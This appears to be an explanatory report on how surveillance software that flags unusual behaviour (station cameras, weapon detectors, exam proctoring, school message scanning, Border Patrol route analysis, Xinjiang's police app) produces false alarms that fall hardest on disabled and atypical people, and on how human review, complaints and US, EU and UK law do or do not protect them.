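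The police are also testing a "black monitor", which shows no pictures until the software detects something. If it works, officers will watch far fewer people who are doing nothing wrong. But they would focus on whoever the software flags, including people who hug, and would not see any attack that it misses.

State law limits Mannheim's software to detecting behaviour that suggests a crime, so it does not look for people lying on the ground. This protects rough sleepers from alerts, but the software also can't raise an alert when someone has collapsed. The state government wants to add medical emergencies and is considering whether the law needs to change.

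Hamburg police tested the same software for three months from July 2023 on Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. Euro Security's *Polizeiarbeit der Zukunft* says the software looked for behaviour such as hitting, kicking, pushing and groups of onlookers, and that staff at the local police station judged each alert. It identified eleven incidents relevant to the police, including a serious assault, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance*. The interior ministry considered the software's value proven.

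Eleven useful alerts are hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts the software gave in total. If it gave 20, more than half were useful, but if it gave 2,000, only about 1 in 180 were. The police nevertheless began a second test, planned to last until September 2026.

Hamburg's metro operator, Hochbahn, is testing separate software. Tageblatt's *Hochbahn überwacht mit KI-Software Haltestellen* (2026) reported in July that it was in use at two stations, with two more to follow. *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* (Kurz, 2026) found hardly any reliable figures on whether it works. *KI-Pilotprojekt der Hamburger U-Bahn* (Matthies, 2026) argues that the software is insensitive to social context and so turns social exclusion into a technical norm. This criticism is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it without published alert counts.

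Berlin went further in October 2026, when police began using software on about 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square with a visible population of homeless people and drug users. The system cost about €1.9 million to set up, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften* (2026). In *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, Schwarzbeck (2026) describes a man who sleeps on a mattress there and says the software must register him whenever he lies down. If so, a trigger that could bring help to someone who has collapsed would also flag this man every night because he has no home to sleep in. The police have not yet published results.

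### A bag of crisps and a clarinet

Weapon-detection software looks for objects rather than behaviour, but small objects in poor pictures can be hard to recognise, so it may also react to how someone stands or holds something. In Cannes, an outstretched arm and someone scratching their nose set off false gun alerts, while the software missed some real guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. After adjustments, it did better at the city's Christmas market, where it detected soldiers' rifles, toy guns and a blunt sword that a visitor had won at a fair. The sword alert was the only weapon alert that sent officers to the scene.

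In October 2025, software from the company Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was sitting outside the school after football practice and had been eating a bag of Doritos. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him, searched him and found the empty bag. Allen said officers told him that the way he had held it, with both hands and one finger out, had looked like a gun.

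The school district's security staff had already reviewed the picture and cancelled the alert, but the principal didn't know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert acknowledged that Allen had no gun but said that its process had worked as intended, since the software was meant to pass possible threats quickly to people who could check them. The system combined event detection with human review, which operators usually offer as the safeguard against false alarms, but the correct review did not protect Allen.

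In December 2025 a school in Florida locked down after software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a pupil with a clarinet. The pupil was wearing a military costume for a dress-up day and, according to the company, held the clarinet like a rifle. ZeroEyes employs people to check its alerts, and they passed this one on. The costume may have made both the software and the reviewers more likely to make the mistake. These two incidents don't show how often such software is wrong.

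Shops use similar methods. The French company Veesion sells software that looks for gestures associated with theft, such as putting goods into a bag or pocket. A shopper on crutches may do this because they have no hand free for a basket. There appears to be no public count of how often such software flags disabled shoppers.

### Do the alerts help?

Operators' main argument for these cameras is that people can't watch every screen. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen staff to watch them. Alerts can be worthwhile even if few are right, as long as each takes a few seconds to check. SNCF staff had to check only about 13 abandoned-object alerts for each useful one. Harmless people may not notice such a check. At Cannes, though, there were so many alerts during the festival that the advantage of quick checks was lost.

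Few alerts led to action, which limited both the benefit and the harm. SNCF staff intervened on alerts three times during the Olympics, each time because someone had entered a forbidden area, and once during the Paralympics. The committee thought the software added little at the Games because exceptional numbers of police were there. It was more useful in places with enough patrols to respond to alerts but too few to watch the whole area, such as an island near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. RATP halved its response time after an alert. The trials may therefore have underestimated the value of detecting intrusions on an ordinary day.

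The evidence is mixed on whether alerts can bring help to someone who has fallen. Willesden Green staff received useful alerts about falls, and TfL credits the system with more than 300 extra announcements telling passengers to stand behind the yellow line, but it did not measure whether accidents decreased. In France, fall detection was so poor that the Paris police dropped it before the operational phase. The success at Willesden Green may not transfer easily to a street, because TfL could rehearse falls repeatedly in front of the same cameras at a single station.

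Even accurate fall detection doesn't show why someone is on the ground. A station worker who finds that the person is resting can leave them alone or offer a chair. A police officer responding to a system meant to detect crime may ask for identification or tell them to move on. The same alert can help or burden someone, depending on who responds and what their orders are.

None of the operators in the London, French and German trials appears to have published a breakdown of false alarms by disability. Privacy rules partly explain this. Hamburg's software on Hansaplatz did not determine age, gender or ethnicity, TfL kept images for 14 days, and RATP kept recordings for 24 hours, leaving little data for a later audit. But staff could have noted a visible wheelchair, cane or crutch when they checked each alert, without identifying anyone. TfL already had software that recognised wheelchairs,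 and could have counted how often they appeared in alerts for lingering, blocked gates or unattended items.

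## What happens when software looks for odd conduct in exams, messages and travel records?

Software can flag harmless people as unusual without watching them in public. Universities use it to monitor students who sit exams at home, schools use it to scan pupils' messages, and police use it to search records of journeys and daily habits. Some of these systems use anomaly detection, while others look for events or habits on a preset list.

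### How exam software measures suspicion

Remote proctoring software records a student through the computer's webcam and microphone and marks moments that might indicate cheating, often by detecting specific events. The University of Florida's *Honorlock AI Flags and Proctor Alerts*, a list for staff who use one such product, includes a face that disappears from view, a sound above a set volume and an attempt to copy text.

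A rival product, Proctorio, adds anomaly detection. In a guide for instructors, Proctorio explains that the software calculates abnormal behaviour "with respect to the rest of the class". The software combines this with the number of suspicious video frames to give each student a suspicion level, a percentage that serves as an outlier score. Instructors see students ranked by this percentage, with the highest in red, and can change how much each behaviour counts. Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021) describes the comparison as highlighting statistically significant differences.

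Comparing students with their classmates keeps them from standing out for behavior the exam requires, such as looking down to work on paper. But a class is a very small sample from which to learn what is normal. Proctorio makes the comparison whenever there are more than three attempts, so as few as four students can set the norm. In a class of 30, a student with tics may be the only one who has them, and would probably stand out in every exam. A ranked list also has somebody at the top even when nobody has cheated.

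Proctorio has given different accounts of how sensitive the comparison is. The guide tells instructors that the software will highlight students whose behaviour is "slightly different" from the rest. But in answers to common complaints, Proctorio (2020) wrote that the software flags "stark irregularity" and that glancing at a clock is unlikely to count.

There is little evidence that the flags catch cheats. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues had 30 computer science students take a test and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six. But six is a small sample, and a system that caught 39% of cheats would still miss all six about one time in twenty. These students were also better than most at evading software.

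### Disabled students' accounts

Nobody appears to have measured the false alarm rate of exam software for neurodivergent students, or for disabled students in general. The evidence consists of interviews, complaints and lawsuits.

Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, interviewed 16 American students who had official adjustments for a disability, such as extra time. One said she was flagged for clicking on a screen magnifier and leaning towards the screen to see it. Her exam ended midway when she reached the maximum number of flags. When she retook it, a more lenient proctor flagged her less often, although her eyesight and magnifier were the same.

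Another student had received flags for stimming and for moving out of the camera's view. A student with ADHD described trying to sit still, becoming more anxious and then moving more, with flapping hands and restless feet. Seven of the 16 said that monitoring had harmed their concentration. Monitoring can therefore increase the movements that trigger flags. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how often this happens, and Kwapisz and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

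The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, argues in *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) that disabled students are more likely to be flagged. It bases this on people's accounts and on reasoning about how the software works. Courtney Bergan, who has a condition that causes uncontrolled eye movements, expected them to trigger flags in future exams. In the exam Bergan had already taken, the problem came from a human proctor, who refused the agreed breaks for medication and the toilet.

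The legal cases mostly concern access and privacy. In *Gordon v. State Bar of California*, three disabled law graduates sued over a remote exam that made no allowance for people who used screen readers, needed scratch paper or could not stay in front of the camera for a whole section. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed a complaint in December 2020 against five proctoring companies, partly over unreliable and undisclosed algorithms. In August 2022 a court ruled that scanning a student's room before a remote test was an unreasonable search (Connecticut Public, 2022), but the ruling did not depend on how well the software identified cheats.

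Proctorio (2021) told six US senators that it had not identified any case where a disability affected the software's accuracy. It stressed that instructors can watch the recording, change the settings for individual students and make every decision about cheating themselves. Human review helps protect students from punishment. But the company's statement is weak evidence about false alarms, because a student who received extra flags and heard nothing more had no reason to report an error. At the time, the company had hired a consultancy to look for settings that might wrongly flag students.

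### Measured differences by skin tone and sex

Researchers do have counts for skin tone and sex. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) examined the output of Respondus Monitor, another widely used product, for 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville. They used photographs taken by the software to sort the students into three broad skin-tone groups.

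| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Average "missing from frame" flags | Share of exam with face detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 4.79 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 92% |

Students with darker skin made up 11% of the group and received about a third of the flags. About four fifths of the gap between them and students with lighter skin came from "missing from frame" flags.

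Men and women received similar numbers of flags overall, but women with darker skin were 5.6 times as likely to be flagged as women with lighter skin. The darker-skinned group included only 24 women, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The researchers also watched the 298 recordings still available to see whether students' conduct explained the gap. They found no significant difference between the groups in how often students left the frame or covered their faces. Students with lighter skin were slightly more likely to be lit from the front, but the researchers thought this difference was too small to account for the results.

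They saw possible cheating in 12 recordings, none of them of Black students. The software had rated eight of the 12 as low priority for review and four as medium or high. It gave about 18% of all students a medium or high rating, so random ratings would have put about two of the 12 in that group, and the difference between two and four could easily be luck.

Respondus Monitor's face flags are errors in event detection, since the software reported a missing face when the student was there. The cause may still resemble the problem anomaly detection has with small groups. Yoder-Himes and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on too few pictures of women with dark skin, and they call for including more. Their figures cover one product in autumn 2020, and later versions may perform differently.

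### What pupils write on school accounts

Thousands of American schools use software to scan what pupils write and store on school accounts. Gaggle, a leading product, looks for signs of specific problems such as bullying, self-harm and suicide, according to Newsday. This makes it closer to event detection than to anomaly detection. But the words and images that suggest these problems also occur in stories, jokes and schoolwork.

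Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to Fortune (2025). School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be of no concern, including more than 200 set off by homework. A precision of just over a third is far higher than any airport program's, mainly because distress is much more common among teenagers than terrorism is among travellers. A school might reasonably accept two false alarms to find one pupil at risk of suicide. The figures do not show how serious the remaining alerts were, or how many pupils in danger the software missed.

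Students in Lawrence sued their school district in August 2025. They say its software wrongly flagged art photographs as child pornography and casual messages as threats, according to AI Incident Database's *Lawrence Public Schools (USD 497)*. The district has since switched to a cheaper product, ManagedMethods. Kansas Reflector's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reported that the superintendent did not answer a question about how the two products compare.

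In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle's monitoring software generated alerts about roughly 10% of the school district's pupils in one year, but about 25% of those at its arts school, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One pupil at the arts school was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. Creative writing may explain much of the gap, but pupils there may also have been in more distress, and the figures include justified alerts. A counsellor in the district defended even the false alarms as a chance to meet pupils she did not know.

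No district appears to have published alert counts broken down by disability. The Federation of American Scientists cites CDT research suggesting that monitoring affects disabled pupils disproportionately, but its example comes from what special education teachers reported, not from a count of alerts.

Better figures exist for threat assessment, in which school staff judge whether a pupil is dangerous. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which pupils receiving special education were 3.9 times as likely as others to be referred for assessment. In one New Mexico district, disabled pupils were 18% of enrolment and the subject of 56% of assessments, a rate nearly six times that of other pupils. These figures do not measure the software, and some referrals may have been justified, but they suggest that an alert about a disabled pupil may reach staff who are already more inclined to see that pupil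 as a threat.

An unusual writing style can also arouse suspicion. In February 2026 a University of Michigan student sued, alleging that staff had mistaken traits linked to her disabilities for signs that AI had written her essays (El-Yaouti, 2026, *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability*). The case concerns graded coursework, not message monitoring.

### Journeys that look abnormal

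The Border Patrol program that led to Alek Schott's stop is closer to anomaly detection, though it also relies on indicators that agents chose in advance, such as a detour that might avoid a checkpoint.

In February 2025, software that looks for odd conduct in travel records led police to stop Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who drove for a small company that carries parcels from immigrant families to Mexico. Tau and Burke found that a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, pulled him over for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone, but that Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Officers questioned him about his route and searched the truck with his consent. They found thousands of dollars in cash but no contraband, and the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime.

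His employer said the money came from customers in Latino communities, who usually paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and dropped their attempt to seize the cash, the truck and the trailer, but the employer had already spent about $20,000 on legal fees. The driver's route drew attention to him, and the cash then seemed to confirm that he was a smuggler, though both were ordinary parts of the business. A courier who serves the border keeps driving the same route, so he may set off the system repeatedly.

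Nobody outside the agency knows how many drivers it has stopped this way or how many were carrying anything illegal. Agents call these "whisper" stops because the local officer finds a traffic offence to justify the stop and hide the tip. Tau and Burke found similar cases in court records, including drivers arrested merely for carrying a few thousand dollars. But court records seldom include drivers whom officers search and release, so they cannot give a false alarm rate. They also cannot show whether people with family or work on both sides of the border are stopped more often, though the choice of features makes that likely.

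Customs and Border Protection has a better argument for watching routes than the TSA had for watching fidgeting, because a smuggler has to collect the goods somewhere and drive them away. The agency says that strict policies, federal law and constitutional protections govern its use of plate readers. Senator Edward Markey asked the agency for details in a November 2025 letter, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

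### Xinjiang: when the state defines normal

Police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags some of them as potentially threatening. Officials receive these flags and enter information through a phone app. The campaign group Human Rights Watch spent 14 months with Cure53, a German security firm, taking the app's code apart to find out what it did, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App*.

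Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the habits that a police app in Xinjiang treated as suspicious. They included not socialising with neighbours, often avoiding the front door and using an unusual amount of electricity. The app also treated it as suspicious to collect money for mosques enthusiastically, preach the Quran without permission, or use WhatsApp or certain other communication tools.

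Most of this is a checklist, like SPOT's, rather than true anomaly detection. Many of the rules Human Rights Watch found were simple conditions, for example that officers should investigate anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. The electricity rule comes closer because it compares a household's consumption with a normal level, so it can flag anyone who farms, renovates a house or owns a welding machine. Many harmless people use power tools and avoid their neighbours, as a bomb-maker might, and anyone who is private, devout and handy can match several entries on the list.

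The religious entries show how much the results depend on who defines normal behavior. The 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang are about half of the region's population but less than 1% of China's. An anomaly detector trained on residents of Xinjiang would probably treat giving to a mosque as ordinary, while one trained on the whole country might score it as rare. The authorities needed neither detector, because they put the practice on the list themselves. A habit shared by most people in a Uyghur village could therefore count as a deviation, whereas the people flagged in the imaginary crowd were at least uncommon.

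The Chinese government presents the wider campaign as a response to terrorism, and Xinjiang had suffered deadly attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in Urumqi. Those attacks explain why police were looking for attackers, but not why mosque donations would help find them. Human Rights Watch later obtained a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees and concluded in *China* (2020) that the system arbitrarily selected Turkic Muslims for possible detention.

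The analysis of the app does not show how the central system weighed each habit, and a list of detainees leaves out everyone officials flagged and then let go, so there is no false alarm rate for Xinjiang either. The penalties may also change the behaviour the system records. If people stop giving to mosques for fear of detention, the few who continue will become unusual even by local standards.

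## What happens to people after a false alarm, and what protects them?

Most false alarms take up a few minutes of a person's time. A typical SPOT search took 13 minutes and ended without an arrest, and many people flagged by a station camera probably never find out. The serious harm comes when a flag leads to questioning or to the police, because at each step an officer watches how the person responds. A tremor or stammer that made someone look unusual in a queue is still there during questioning, and stress may make it worse.

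### From a flag to handcuffs

An extra search can make a traveller miss a flight, but nobody appears to count how often this happens. According to GAO, the TSA also did not track how long disabled passengers waited for assistance, although Congress had required it in 2018 to report estimates.

Questioning someone gives an officer more behavior to misread. *Disability's Fourth Amendment* (Morgan, 2022) describes a Kentucky trooper who pulled over Abdourahman Jabbi for veering off the road. Jabbi told the trooper that he had a stutter. It makes him pause before speaking, and he tends to look away out of embarrassment. The court accepted that his stutter may have caused these reactions but still called them "reasonably concerning". The trooper found 27 pounds of marijuana, so this was not a false alarm, but an innocent driver with the same stutter would have looked the same.

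A search can go wrong when the person does not understand it or can't bear to be touched. In Ferguson, Missouri, police stopped a man who was running with a shopping cart because he "seemed suspicious". Their file described him as obviously mentally disabled. When he refused a pat-down, they took him to the ground, and when he pulled his arms away, they used a Taser on his neck. They charged him only with failure to comply and resisting arrest, both of which arose from the stop.

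Explaining does not always help. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic man who needed sugar, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Graham's friend explained that he was having a "sugar reaction", but officers handcuffed Graham as he drifted in and out of consciousness, and one insisted that he was drunk. Graham was left with a broken foot and an injured shoulder. In another case Morgan cites, police beat and arrested a deaf man whom they accused of lying about being deaf. The raters in Lim's experiment became less suspicious when they learned of a reason for someone's manner, but they had no cause to doubt it.

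In 2017 an off-duty Chicago police sergeant shot and wounded Ricardo Hayes, an unarmed 18-year-old with intellectual and developmental disabilities who had wandered away from his group home. Hayes survived. The sergeant said Hayes had been behaving suspiciously and had run off when questioned. He also said Hayes had moved as if to draw a gun, but a video contradicted this.

Morgan chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so they don't show how often such encounters go wrong. None of them began with software, but an automated alert could start the same sequence, and the officer would arrive already suspicious.

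A London police facial recognition system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, to a suspect. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* reports that officers held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. Thompson could at least prove that he was not the suspect, whereas a person flagged for an odd walk or route has no document that would clear them of suspicion.

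### Does a human reviewer correct the error?

Operators usually answer criticism of false alarms by saying that a person makes the final decision, and that person often catches mistakes. Baltimore County school staff received thousands of gun alerts after 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to an inspector general's report described by The Banner, a local news site.

Human review did not protect Taki Allen, the pupil with the bag of crisps, because the principal acted on the alert 11 minutes after safety staff had cancelled it. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the county police. A reviewer's correct decision protects the person flagged only if everyone else who received the alert learns of that decision before acting.

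Reviewers may also defer to the machine, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in aviation, medical diagnosis and other work, with its strength varying by task, interface and whether anyone holds the user to account. In the first independent review of London's facial recognition trials, published in 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to approach the people the system picked out even when those people did not match the watchlist. In 2021, Fussey and other sociologists argued that the alert primes officers because the suspicion starts with a computer's suggestion rather than something they noticed themselves.

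In a study at the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Both groups followed the advice in 55% of cases. The professionals did not simply obey the system, but they were no more likely to reject its advice when it discriminated, even though human review is supposed to catch discrimination.

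In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on checking labels suggested by AI, participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. People who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer mistakes. For security staff, the easier option depends on how the system works. A guard who can close an alert with one click may dismiss nearly all of them, while an officer who must justify each dismissal in writing may prefer to search the traveller. Fear of letting an attacker through would also encourage searches.

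Other research is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of those nine had paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something like their real job, as they did in all four studies that found none. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, and several studies in which users often overrode such advice.

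Experience may therefore make security officers less deferential than volunteers, but few experiments have tested police or intelligence staff, according to a student researcher's notice published by the College of Policing. Screening also differs from most of these tasks because nearly every flag is false, so a reviewer who accepts a flag without checking it will almost always be wrong.

Overriding the machine doesn't guarantee fairness either. *Man and machine* describes Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of sentencing, in which a convicted person's race, age, marital status and employment all helped predict whether the judge departed from the algorithm's advice. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. In the European experiment, fair advice reduced gender bias in the professionals' decisions but did not eliminate it.

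### When the reviewer finds the same people odd

Anomaly flags are harder to correct than event alerts, because the reviewer may agree that the person is moving unusually. The reviewer then has to decide whether the movement is suspicious, and their sense of what is normal may come from much the same population as the detector's.

The Inclusive Design Research Centre argues that automated flagging systems usually treat the bodies and behaviour of average, non-disabled people as the norm. It recommends human supervision at border crossings and in exams, but warns that reviewers often have too little time to judge carefully. Prejudice may add to the problem. Morgan cites a study in which police saw people with "mental impairments" as more threatening and expected them to be harder to arrest.

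In the imaginary crowd, the detector flagged 666 harmless people in the majority and 1,181 in the smaller group. Suppose reviewers clear 90% of those in the majority, whose behaviour they find easy to explain, but only 60% of those in the smaller group. About 67 people in the majority and 472 in the smaller group would then be searched. Review would spare more than 1,300 people a search, but the smaller group's share of the false alarms that remain would rise from 64% to 88%. These clearance rates are assumptions, and no security agency appears to have published real ones by group.

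Reviewers could reduce the gap between atypical people and everyone else if they had information the detector lacks. An officer who recognises Parkinson's disease can clear a stiff, trembling traveller at a glance. The officer might also ask, but then travellers must disclose a private diagnosis to avoid a search, and those who cannot or will not do so may still be searched. For this reason, the Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends that appeals should not depend on disclosing a disability.

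### What complaints can show

Complaints are one of the main ways the TSA learns of possible discrimination. GAO reported in 2019 that the agency had received about 3,700 complaints of civil rights and civil liberties violations in screening between October 2015 and February 2018. About half lacked information needed for a review, such as the airport or the date. The TSA branch that handles them reviewed 2,059 complaints, including some that arrived by other routes. It found indications of potential discrimination and unprofessional conduct in 1,066 of them and recommended refresher training in response. The complaints covered all checkpoint screening, so they do not measure how often behaviour detection went wrong.

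DHS said it was pleased that there had been "only" 3,700 complaints. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Perspectives on TSA's Policies to Prevent Unlawful Profiling* (2019), Mike Rogers, the committee's senior Republican, divided nearly 3 billion screenings by the 1,066 cases and got one case for every 2.8 million passengers. He called the cases substantiated, which is stronger than GAO's wording. He also counted four years of passengers, while the complaints came from 29 months. At roughly 2 million passengers a day, the rate for those 29 months would be closer to one in 1.7 million.

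Both rates are tiny, and Rogers had a fair point that the figures don't suggest rampant profiling by officers. But they are a poor measure of the risk to people whom scanners or checklists single out, because the calculation divides the complaints among everyone who flies. It also leaves out people who had a problem but didn't complain. In the transgender survey mentioned earlier, about 6,300 respondents had experienced a problem at airport security related to their gender in the past year. The TSA received 131 complaints about the screening of transgender passengers in the following year, which is a large gap even though not every problem justifies a complaint.

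All seven organisations that GAO consulted for its 2022 report said that passengers often did not know how to complain, and that some thought it would take too long or achieve nothing. Passengers have 180 days to file, but officials at the airports GAO visited said that checkpoint video, a main source of evidence, could be deleted after as few as 14 days. Someone who complains after three weeks may therefore have no video to support their account.

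GAO counted 34,542 complaints of discrimination from 2016 to 2021, including disability complaints, which a separate branch handles. In 2019 racial profiling or discrimination was the largest single category, with 1,175 complaints, but the four largest disability categories (medication and medical supplies, wheelchairs and scooters, other mobility disabilities, and diabetes) totaled 2,872. Many of these complaints may have been about equipment or rude treatment rather than an alarm.

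The TSA could not say how many complaints had merit or led to discipline. It kept the records in three systems with no common identifier, and its data did not readily separate complaints about offensive remarks from complaints about screening practices. That distinction matters for people flagged by a detector, because every officer may have followed the rules, and retraining officers does not stop a scanner from reacting to a turban.

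In March 2023 the TSA told airports to display a revised notice that explains how to complain and has a code linking to the complaint form, and GAO closed its recommendation on informing passengers. The TSA also planned a single system for tracking complaints.

The DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which can investigate complaints about any part of the department, including the TSA, shrank from 147 staff in January 2025 to about 40, according to court records summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CIS Ombudsman, DHS Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and Immigration Detention Ombudsman* (2025). It directly investigated 3% of the complaints it received, compared with about 20% in the past. It used to accept complaints in ten languages besides English and in several ways, but now accepts them only in English and only through an online portal. This is likely to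 exclude some of the travellers whom officers are most prone to misread.

### American law: oddness can count as suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It should in principle protect people flagged as outliers, because its protection doesn't depend on belonging to a recognised group. To detain a person briefly, police need reasonable suspicion based on specific facts that an officer can state.

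Morgan argues that the courts have let unusual conduct supply those facts. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld an airport stop based on six factors, including nervousness, and said that individually innocent acts can together justify suspicion. That ruling permits the same adding up of small oddities that led police to David Mery. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Court called "nervous, evasive behavior" a pertinent factor and allowed officers to stop people to resolve ambiguity in their conduct. Morgan concludes that the law treats a certain kind of body and mind as the norm and exposes everyone else to police attention.

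Some courts have tried to limit how much nervousness counts toward suspicion. One federal appeals court counts only signs of nervousness "beyond those normally anticipated" in an encounter with police. This protects most anxious people but not those with an anxiety disorder, whose ordinary fear exceeds the normal amount. Nervousness is also only one factor among several, and Morgan acknowledges that it was not decisive in *Sokolow*. However, her evidence may understate the problem, because harmless people whom police search and release rarely appear in cases on the legality of a search. Those cases usually reach the courts because police found something and the defendant wants it excluded.

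Police may never have to defend an outlier score in court, though it seems a weak basis for a stop because it is not a specific fact about a crime. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer's real motive does not matter if the driver has broken a traffic law. The "whisper" stops that follow Border Patrol's tips depend on this rule. Alek Schott won his case because the jury did not believe he had committed the traffic offence. A driver who really was five miles an hour over the limit would have had a much harder case. The Fourth Amendment helps even less at airports, because courts allow checkpoint searches without individual suspicion.

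Disability law offers more protection in some respects. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in programmes run by federal agencies, including airport screening. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not bind these agencies. A disabled person can use section 504 to support a demand for a different way of being screened. It is less useful after a false alarm, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that people cannot win damages from federal agencies for breaching it. It also does not protect people who are unusual but not disabled.

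Rules against discriminatory effects address practices that unintentionally burden one group more than others, which is how outlier detection usually does harm. The federal government has been scaling them back. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintended racial and ethnic disparities in organizations it funds, such as local police forces. These rules never covered people who belonged to no protected group, but they could have prompted an agency to track whom its software flagged.

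### The European Union: rules by purpose

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts systems mainly by purpose. It bans some uses and classes others as high-risk, for which developers and users have duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

| Use of AI | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
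| Inferring emotions elsewhere, including at borders | High-risk |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime, solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned |
| Predicting crime from profiling combined with other evidence | High-risk |
| Lie detectors used by police or border authorities | High-risk |
| Assessing the security risk posed by a traveller entering the EU | High-risk |
| Watching students for cheating in tests | High-risk |

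The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties in the table, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. AI components of the EU's large border and migration databases must comply by the end of 2030 if they enter use before August 2027.

The Act's definitions leave room for outlier detection. The Act defines emotion recognition as software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour). That would cover a system like FAST, which claimed to detect an intention to cause harm. It would probably not cover a system that only flags an unusual walk and leaves the guard to draw the conclusion, though the effect on a disabled walker could be the same. The ban on predicting crime contains the word "solely", so a system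 that also uses some verifiable facts linked to a crime can fall outside it. According to the preamble, the ban also does not stop customs authorities from using known trafficking routes to predict where illegal goods are, which resembles Border Patrol's use of licence plates.

Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This should help groups that someone thinks to test. A rare condition shared by a handful of people in the data would be easy to miss, for the same reasons that disability is hard to audit. The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may help, but the experiments described above suggest that workload and task design also matter.

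The most useful provision for an outlier is the right to an explanation, because it does not depend on belonging to a group. A person can ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that has legal effects or similarly significant consequences for them. This would cover a refusal of entry but might not cover a ten-minute search. Exceptions for law enforcement may apply, and the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security.

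### Britain: a claim without a comparison group

Under section 15 of the UK's Equality Act 2010, an organisation discriminates if it treats a disabled person unfavourably because of something that arises from their disability and cannot justify doing so. A traveller searched because of a tremor would not need statistics showing that the software flags people with tremors more often, or even need to find another person with one. This makes the claim well suited to outlier detection, which may affect too few people with any one condition to produce such statistics.

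The organisation has two main defences. The first is that the treatment was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing an attack is plainly a legitimate aim, but proportionality is harder to show if the indicator doesn't work or a gentler check would do. The second is that the organisation did not know, and could not reasonably have known, of the disability. That may excuse the original flag, since software can seldom identify why someone is shaking, but this defence would be much harder to rely on after the traveller has explained.

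People flagged for religious dress or an unfamiliar manner would normally have to claim indirect discrimination, which requires evidence that a practice puts their group at a particular disadvantage. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that opaque systems can make discrimination harder to discover. It also notes that an algorithm may still do better than human officers who discriminate, so the choice of comparison matters. Public bodies must also consider equality before they act, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not properly checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Public bodies have a similar duty to check behaviour-detecting software, whoever makes it.

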